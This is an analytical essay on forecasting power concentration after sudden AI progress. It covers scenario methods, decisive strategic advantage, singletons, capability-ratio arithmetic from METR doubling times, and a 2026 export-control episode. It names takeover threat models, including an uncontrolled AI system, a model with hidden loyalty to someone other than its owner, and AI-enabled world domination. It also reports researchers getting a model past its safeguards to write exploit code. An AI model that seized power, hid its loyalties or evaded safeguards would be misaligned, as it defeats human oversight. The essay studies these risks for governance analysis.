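# Projecting who holds power after a sudden technological change

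## What the method is and what it assumes

When a new technology arrives suddenly and gives its holder a large advantage, political and economic power can change hands before rivals and institutions can respond. One way to study such a change is to suppose that one group has the technology and others do not, then ask who would hold power ten years later. The analyst then repeats the exercise with a different group, such as a company instead of a government or an alliance instead of a single state. Most current work of this kind concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier writers applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons and to nanotechnology, the proposed building of materials and machines atom by atom.

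*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, sketches four near-term worlds that differ in who controls AI development. In one, American companies keep the lead and the government buys what they invent. In another, the US government takes over computing resources, data centres and talent, much as it did with the Manhattan Project, and other governments start rival programmes for fear of falling behind. In a third, a surprise Chinese breakthrough alarms American military leaders. In a fourth, an international consortium of governments, firms and universities brings economic growth and safer systems. Because the Chinese scenario also includes an unexpected leap in capability, and the consortium scenario assumes a good deal of goodwill, it is hard to tell how much of each outcome comes from who is in charge.

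### The four links

A full projection has four steps: a jump in technology, an actor who controls it, the conversion of that control into power, and the resulting distribution of power. Each step depends on an assumption, and a reader who rejects any of these assumptions has reason to doubt the projection, even if the rest of it is careful.

The jump is a discontinuous transition, a change in technology too large and fast for institutions and rivals to adjust to while it happens. The method assumes a jump this large, which is a demanding requirement. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a single AI project might come to dominate the world. One estimate in that discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A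 participant thought this too strict, since a project could target one decisive part of the world, such as its armies, or steal what it did not make. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a suddenly rich firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize other people's. He did allow that if AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent, though the same change would matter little if it came slowly.

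The controller is the person, group, organisation, state or AI system that decides how to use the technology and who else may use it. The method assumes that the analyst can identify the controller, but naming a country is often not specific enough. When a participant in the same discussion suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace found this plausible but added that any small group involved would have struggled to do so. The analyst therefore needs one projection for the United States and another for a small group of Americans. The controller can also change. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, points out that a government can watch a company build powerful AI and take it over once the company's growing power becomes clear. A projection that starts with a company in control may therefore have to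 end with a state in control.

Conversion is the process by which a technical capability becomes military, political or economic power. It takes time, because a laboratory with a better weapon design still has to get the weapons built, and a firm with cheaper methods still has to find customers. The method therefore assumes that control lasts long enough to matter. How long it lasts depends on the lead, which is the time by which the controller is ahead of its nearest rival, and on diffusion, which is the spread of the technology to other users, firms or countries by sale, copying, theft or independent invention. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of very capable AI, gives its fictional leading company a lead of three to nine months. Even a nine-month lead matters little if conversion takes ten years, but it may be enough if the technology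 speeds up conversion itself.

The last link is the resulting distribution of power. Power may become concentrated, meaning that a very small group makes the decisions that matter and others cannot remove or constrain it, or the technology may spread and something like the old balance return. This step assumes that the controller's aims shape the outcome. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people with an overwhelming advantage have reasons to hold back, such as a reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Bostrom thinks that many of these restraints would not apply to an AI system. If so, the same lead could produce quite different results depending on who or what holds it. An analyst who believes that competition pushes every controller in the same direction should expect the projections to be similar, which would make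 it much less important who gets the technology first.

### Terms used in work on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at them. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. It is the usual reason for expecting AI to bring a discontinuous transition.

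Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice now. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state that can destroy its rivals does not have a decisive strategic advantage if they can still destroy it.

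A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a single moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced on one another. A singleton is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which belongs to one actor. An actor with that advantage may decline to create a singleton, and a singleton may form through gradual agreement without anyone having had a technological lead.

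Forethought's note joins all five terms into one argument. The first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence as well. Unless other actors check it quickly, it then has a decisive strategic advantage and becomes a de facto world government, even if nobody planned one. The argument holds only if the explosion is fast, lasts long enough, and can proceed without outside help, and Forethought says it does not know whether these conditions will hold. The argument is weakest on conversion. Forethought lists things the project might do, such as automating more than 99 percent of the economy or disarming every other military power without bloodshed, but calls the list speculative and does not work out the steps. The first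 alternative outcome it lists is "Not much", in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

### Projections, forecasts and recommendations

A conditional projection describes what would follow if a given group controlled the technology, but not how likely that is. A forecast includes a likelihood, and a recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do. Readers can easily mistake one for another because all three can be written as stories about the future.

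The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has published a forecast and a recommendation in much the same narrative style. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its title misled some readers, because 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2026 the group released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Its authors put the odds that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A therefore describes something its authors think unlikely, and its value as a recommendation depends on whether the plan would work if governments adopted it. Kokotajlo estimates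 that even then there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

A conditional projection can be useful even when its condition is improbable. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, but a planner might still want to know what would follow if they were wrong. Projections also don't require, at first, an estimate of how likely the condition is. Forecasters usually start such an estimate by counting how often an event occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, observes that no such count exists for the transition to transformative AI, and proposes testing each strategy against several futures as a complement to forecasting. If a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, a decision-maker still has to judge which futures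 are more likely, but will at least know from the projections which probabilities are worth estimating.

Moving from a projection to a recommendation also requires care. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, this is a reason to want a coalition of democratic governments to run it. The note does not claim that such a coalition would be best overall, because the world-government scenario is only one of many that bear on the choice.

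### Where the method came from

SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that Herman Kahn, a strategist who joined RAND in 1947, is widely credited with originating the technique. Kahn worked on nuclear war, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that planners had to rely on theory because nobody had fought the kind of war they anticipated. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that leads plausibly to some situation, with branching points where a critical choice sends events one way or another. He valued scenarios because they serve as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones, and because they force the analyst to deal with details that abstract argument passes over. To critics who found scenarios unrealistic, he replied that a scenario is not a predictive device, and that they should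 criticize the particular scenario rather than the method. This is a fair reply, but it also means that a scenario's vividness is no evidence that it will happen. Kahn conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on. Later researchers tried to reduce that problem with morphological analysis, which systematically lists combinations of variables.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler discussed assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He called whoever developed them first the "leading force", and presumed that a government or group of governments would control it. He thought the leading force would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage", and would probably use it to keep opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt.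 In the past a country could lag by several years and still keep a rough military balance, but Drexler thought a lag of a single day could be fatal with fast-replicating machines or advanced AI.

Nuclear weapons can smash armies, but they cannot directly occupy territory or rule people. Drexler argued that an aggressive state could convert nanotechnology and AI into the power to do both, even against a population determined to resist. He then specified who would control the technology by asking readers to pretend that they, "the good guys", could make policy for the leading force, and compared strategies that ranged from research bans to joint development with the Soviet Union. He preferred that the democracies keep their lead and use it to build automated defences. The weakness is that his hopeful result depends on his assumption about who was leading, which he made to simplify matters.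 Mark Gubrud considered the same technology in a paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and gave nearly the opposite advice. He held that unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war, and that assemblers would ultimately require an integrated international security system.

Bostrom's 2005 paper cites Drexler when it says that a singleton is a plausible outcome if one agency gains a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. The paper gave the method a general end state, in which the controller could be anything from a dictator to a machine, and a reason to care who or what that controller is. A badly run state today may lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration, or reform by following a more successful neighbour, but none of these could correct a bad singleton. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014)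 then linked the number of powers left at the end to the speed of the transition. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If the transition takes years or decades, several projects may advance together without any getting far enough ahead to dominate. A transition of intermediate length could go either way. The book also noted that a large lead is harder to keep when followers copy the leader's ideas.

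*AI 2027* added dates, quantities and an explicit branch. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a scenario in 2021 that ran only to 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the actors involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, "race", they wrote a second, "slowdown", to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The dated claims let readers compare the scenario with events. Readers can also compare the two endings, where the technology and the leading company start out much the same and later decisions account for most of the difference. This second comparison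 is imperfect because the team set out to make the slowdown branch more hopeful and revised it several times. Rodriguez and Cox describe the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

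## Defining the jump and measuring the lead

Before choosing a controller, an analyst has to settle how large the jump is, how fast it happens, and how long the controller stays ahead. Size is how much more the technology can do afterwards than before. Speed is the calendar time the change takes. A modest jump that nobody can match for ten years may matter much more to its controller than a very large one that a rival matches a week later.

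### How often technologies have jumped

Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last updated in 2020. They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / previous yearly progress − years elapsed

Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new version scores 800, it has gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

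The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained at least one of a century or more. Twelve had a large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Some famous inventions produced no comparable jump. Breech-loading rifles did not abruptly raise the firing rate of guns, because other guns already fired about as fast. The best chess programs did not make a jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

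Twelve trends out of 38, or 32 percent, is a poor estimate of how often technologies jump, because the researchers picked trends that they expected to contain jumps. They treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Many of the trends also cover centuries. On average, a trend had about one large and robust jump per thousand years, which is roughly a one percent chance per decade.

The result also depends heavily on the growth trend one assumes and on what one measures. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had already been accelerating along a steeper curve. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16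 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Six trends are too few to prove much, but they are a reason to be suspicious of projections that start from a jump in a single feature.

### From a lead to a capability ratio

If capability grows by steady doubling, an analyst can convert a lead in months into a ratio. The rival is now where the controller was one lead ago. Since then, the controller's capability has doubled as many times as the doubling time fits into the lead:

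capability ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used doubling time for AI. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, a developer with a one-month lead has models whose time horizon is 2^(1/3.6), or about 1.2, times that of its rival's models. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

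If AI research sped up until each doubling took only two weeks, a 26-week lead would contain 13 doublings, and the ratio would be 2^13, or about 8,000. The same lead can therefore be minor or enormous:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 90 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8,000 |

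METR's doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this would not affect the formula, which uses only the doubling time. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the ratio for a six-month lead between 2.9 and 3.6.

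A bigger problem is that the pace may change during the lead. Suppose the controller spends three months at today's pace and the next three months doubling every two weeks. After about 0.8 doublings and then 6.5 more, it is about 160 times as capable as a rival that is still six months behind. The formula with a single doubling time would give either 3.2 or 8,000, depending on which pace the analyst chose. When progress is accelerating, adding up the controller's doublings during the lead works better.

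A six-month lead gives the controller only six months alone with each new capability, however high the ratio, so the time conversion takes matters as much as before.

### Why a ratio of task lengths is not a ratio of power

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every eight-hour job. The human testers start each task without background, like new employees, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. They also have clear instructions and results a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

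Equal ratios between time horizons do not represent equal improvements in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem affects every measure of AI capability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no scale of AI capability has equal steps in that sense, so there is no definite answer to how many times better one model is than another.

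Power also depends on things that a time horizon leaves out, such as how much computing power a group has to run its models. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on recursive self-improvement (RSI), Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. An AI company and a small business with the same model would have a capability ratio of 1 but very different amounts of power.

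How much a lead matters also depends on whether it crosses a threshold. A ratio of 1.2 could be decisive if it lets the controller break into a rival's military network when it would otherwise fail, while even a ratio of 100 could matter little if both sides can already do everything important. The ratio is most useful for prompting the analyst to name particular tasks that the controller can do and the rival cannot. The analyst can then use those tasks to work out how the lead converts into power.

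### How large the current leads are

The lead of closed AI models over open-weight models is much easier to measure than some other leads. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and test it against the closed models that companies sell access to. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

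Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September, with a task-length ratio of 1.74. This ratio fits the formula with Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. With METR's later figure of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla also estimated that the horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months. If both of Mozilla's doubling times held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Extrapolating this far is risky because, as Mozilla notes, the gap resets with every cycle of releases.

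The lead also varies by skill. On cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For a projection in which the controller uses AI to attack computer networks, this figure is more relevant than an average over all skills. For comparisons across several years, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was designed.

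Estimates of the gap between the United States and China often rest on the same open-weight models. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented Mozilla's estimate as a gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier, and Raschka's result for Kimi suggests a gap of about three months. Either figure could be too high if Chinese companies have better models that they have not released, or too low if American companies do.

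Estimates in months of the gap between the leading American companies are harder to find. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project's variation on *AI 2027*, assumes that two American companies are one month behind the leader and that the main Chinese company is more than six months behind. These are assumptions in a story, though the project chose a close American race because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026. At the current doubling time, a one-month lead corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. A lead can also end quickly. In the scenario, Chinese agents steal the leading American model, which suddenly gives the main Chinese company its rival's technology.

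Outsiders know least about the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release, which may be the most important unknown for this kind of projection. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's recent acceleration shows up clearly only when one counts its internal models, but the public evidence does not show how many months ahead those models are. If a company kept its best model to itself for two months, a rival 93 days behind the public frontier would be about five months behind that model, and the ratio at today's doubling time would rise from 1.8 to about 2.6.

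### Sudden change or slow adoption

All of this assumes that AI capability will keep growing quickly and that this growth will matter outside the laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for both assumptions in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By their estimate, the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability grow 25-fold a year. Once AI systems contribute as much to research as humans do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade.

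In MacAskill and Moorhouse's more moderate scenario, more computing power and ordinary improvements in software are enough to raise AI research effort about a hundred-billion-fold over ten years, so their argument does not require AI to improve itself without limit. An intelligence explosion in software alone would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the performance of AI software. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress soon fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this feedback loop would sustain itself.

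To show what such a pace would mean for institutions, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They expect decisions to suffer because people, elections and slow experiments would not speed up to match.

A century of progress could happen in a decade without a single jump in AI Impacts' sense, because the pace could increase steadily. After the printing press arrived, for example, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Measuring jumps in years of progress also works badly for a technology that is already improving very fast. At 3.6 months per doubling, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, so METR's time horizon would have to leap about ten-billion-fold to count as even a moderate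 jump. For AI, it makes more sense to compare the pace of change with the time a legislature or a rival needs to respond.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this comparison is less alarming than it looks. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers improve the methods, firms turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to learn to use those products. Training, regulation and reorganisation limit the speed of the later steps. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption is slower still because users wait for proof that a system is reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI can improve rapidly on tests while the economy changes slowly, which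 gives rivals and governments time to adjust.

Both arguments could be correct about different parts of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse's feedback loop would run inside AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as the models work. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mostly to everyone else. A company might then have an immense technical lead while hospitals and factories had hardly changed. A projection should focus on whether the controller can gain power without waiting for others to adopt its technology, as it might by hacking but not by selling software to hospitals.

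The best evidence for an acceleration inside AI companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further increase over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the assessment on trust.

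These findings support the claim that AI is already helping to build better AI, but they do not establish that the process will sustain itself. Doubling the pace of progress for a year would put it one year ahead of the old trend. The pace would have to keep rising to produce the much larger jump that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the gains are narrow. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. This matters for the feedback loop because AI systems that cannot judge which research is worth doing will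 still need people to tell them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, Naam's reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies about 12 minutes of real work. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the longer horizons indirectly, from a general index of capability, and had little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own models quickly, so finding such a large gap inside them lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. So far, there is better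 evidence for an acceleration in work that computers can check than for a jump across the whole economy.

### If there is no jump

Without a jump, the analyst can't reasonably give one group the technology and hold everything else still, because rivals catch up, legislatures pass laws and customers change suppliers during the period being projected. The analyst has to divide that period into steps of perhaps a year and ask, at each step, who has access to the technology, who is using it, and how others have responded. How quickly particular industries adopt the technology matters more than when it was invented, and so does access to the other things users need, such as computing power, skilled staff and permission from regulators. If capability doubled only once a year, a company with a three-month lead would have about 1.2 times the capability of its nearest rival, and it would be hard to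 argue that the future depended on which company was first.

A decisive strategic advantage is then no longer a reasonable starting assumption, but power could still become concentrated. One firm might buy up its competitors over 20 years. Or people might slowly lose influence as institutions come to need them less, a scenario known as gradual disempowerment.

An analyst who is unsure whether a jump will happen can run each projection twice, keeping the controller and the lead the same but changing the doubling time from two weeks to today's 3.6 months or longer. If the choice of controller matters only in the two-week run, the conclusion depends on an intelligence explosion, and a reader who does not expect one has little reason to accept it.

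## Identifying who would control the technology

The obvious candidates to control the technology tend to overlap. For example, the United States, Google and the president are not three separate cases, because the president might control the technology through the government, and the government might control it through Google. A list of candidates can also leave out an important case, such as an AI system that no one controls any longer.

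### A list without overlaps or gaps

One way to avoid both problems is to ask four questions in a fixed order:

1. Do people have the final say over the technology? If not, the controller is the AI system itself.
2. If they do, does a single person or organisation decide how to use it? If several have it and none can overrule the others, there are many independent holders.
3. If a single organisation decides, can one person in it overrule everyone else? If so, the controller is one leader, who might be a president or a chief executive.
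4. If nobody can, what kind of organisation is it? It may be a government under its normal checks, an alliance of states, or a company.

Every situation then falls into exactly one of six cases, provided that "company" covers any private organisation and "one leader" includes a small clique that nobody else can remove. The order of the questions matters because a chief executive who can ignore the board counts as one leader, even though the organisation is still legally a company.

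When a company and a government can each block the other, the analyst should ask the questions about one decision at a time, because the actor who decides whether to release a model may not be the one who decides whether to use it in war. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recommends a similar approach. It treats nationalisation as the far end of a range and distinguishes between who has custody of a system, who may use it, and who can release it.

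### Four tests of control

People use "control" to mean at least four things. Ownership is legal title to the system. Possession means having the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that run them. Authority is a recognised right to give orders, and obedience is whether people and machines carry them out.

Control over AI is often split between different actors. A developer may own a model that runs in another company's data centre. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The US government typically owns no part of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, yet has great control over them as their main buyer and regulator. Obedience is the hardest part of control to observe from outside. Engineers may refuse military work, and a model may have a hidden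 loyalty to someone other than its owner.

Because none of these settles the matter alone, it is more useful to ask what an actor could do with the system if others resisted. Four tests cover most of what matters:

- **Stop:** can the actor shut the system down or halt its development?
- **Redirect:** can it give the system different tasks, or change what the system refuses to do?
- **Copy:** can it get a working version that it can run without the present holder's help?
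- **Deny:** can it keep others from using the system?

An actor that can only stop a system has a veto, which is much less than the power to use it. Each new copy of the technology makes it harder to deny to others, because whoever holds the copy can share it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. A government that needs six months to stop a company also does not control the technology if the company can turn its lead into power in three.

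### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

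The US government learned of this, and on 12 June it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm. The order took effect at once, and because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for every customer.

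Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

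The government easily passed the first test. It stopped both models three days after their release without owning any part of Anthropic. But it relied on Anthropic's staff to do so, so the episode doesn't show whether the government could stop a company that refused to obey.

It could also deny the models to others, and it decided which organisations got Mythos back first. But it could not stop people from getting the same abilities from other models. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this, but if it was right, the order did very little to limit who had these abilities.

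There is less evidence that the government could redirect the models. Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended existing work. The company had earlier refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* recounts that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. That designation punished the company, but it does not show that the government could make Claude do what Anthropic forbids.

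The episode also did not show that the government could copy the models. Anthropic promised access for testing and did not mention handing over the weights. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, but this does not establish that the agency could keep running it without Anthropic.

An intelligence explosion depends more on what happens inside a company than on what it sells. By Anthropic's account, the order applied to foreign employees but not American ones, and it did not require the company to stop training new models. A government could use such an order to control every public release while the company kept improving a model that only its staff could use.

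### Licensing in practice

The order's legal basis is uncertain because the government never published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about particular chip buyers in China, but never one this broad. The government withdrew the controls within three weeks, so it is still unclear whether a court would have upheld them.

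Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it reportedly received approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which holds different political views, reaches much the same conclusion.

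Adam Conner, who had made this argument for the Center for American Progress, returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The government had still not released its framework, and he noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

"Licensing" fairly describes how companies now behave but may exaggerate what the government could enforce. In a separate article, Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. If so, much of the government's control depends on companies preferring not to challenge it. OpenAI may have agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, as Conner suggests,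 or because it wanted good relations with the government.

### Would governments take control of AGI?

People who expect governments to take control of AGI usually mean more than blocking a release. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, written more than a year before the June order, argues that national security officials will recognise AGI as a source of power before most politicians do. At first, a few officials could informally visit each company and ask to follow its progress. Existing laws on military technology would make refusing unwise, and the government could take formal control later if AGI seemed close.

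The essay's legal claims came partly from asking chatbots, although the export controls have since made them more believable. Its historical evidence is mixed. By its account, governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, slowed missile technology somewhat, and failed to control cryptography. Cryptography may be the most worrying comparison, because software is far easier to copy than a uranium enrichment plant.

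The Cairo Review expects the United States government to first require AI companies to report what they are doing, then attach conditions to training and releasing models, and then bring the companies into classified military work. The government would nationalise them only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The process could speed up if a model had plainly dangerous abilities, officials learned about a major advance too late, the military came to depend on AI, or China made a breakthrough. Otherwise, the most likely result is something like the defence industry, where privately owned companies work under close government direction.

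China's government has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them in many other ways, including through data rules, model registration and the allocation of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. Private ownership of a Chinese AI company is therefore weak evidence that its owners would control AGI.

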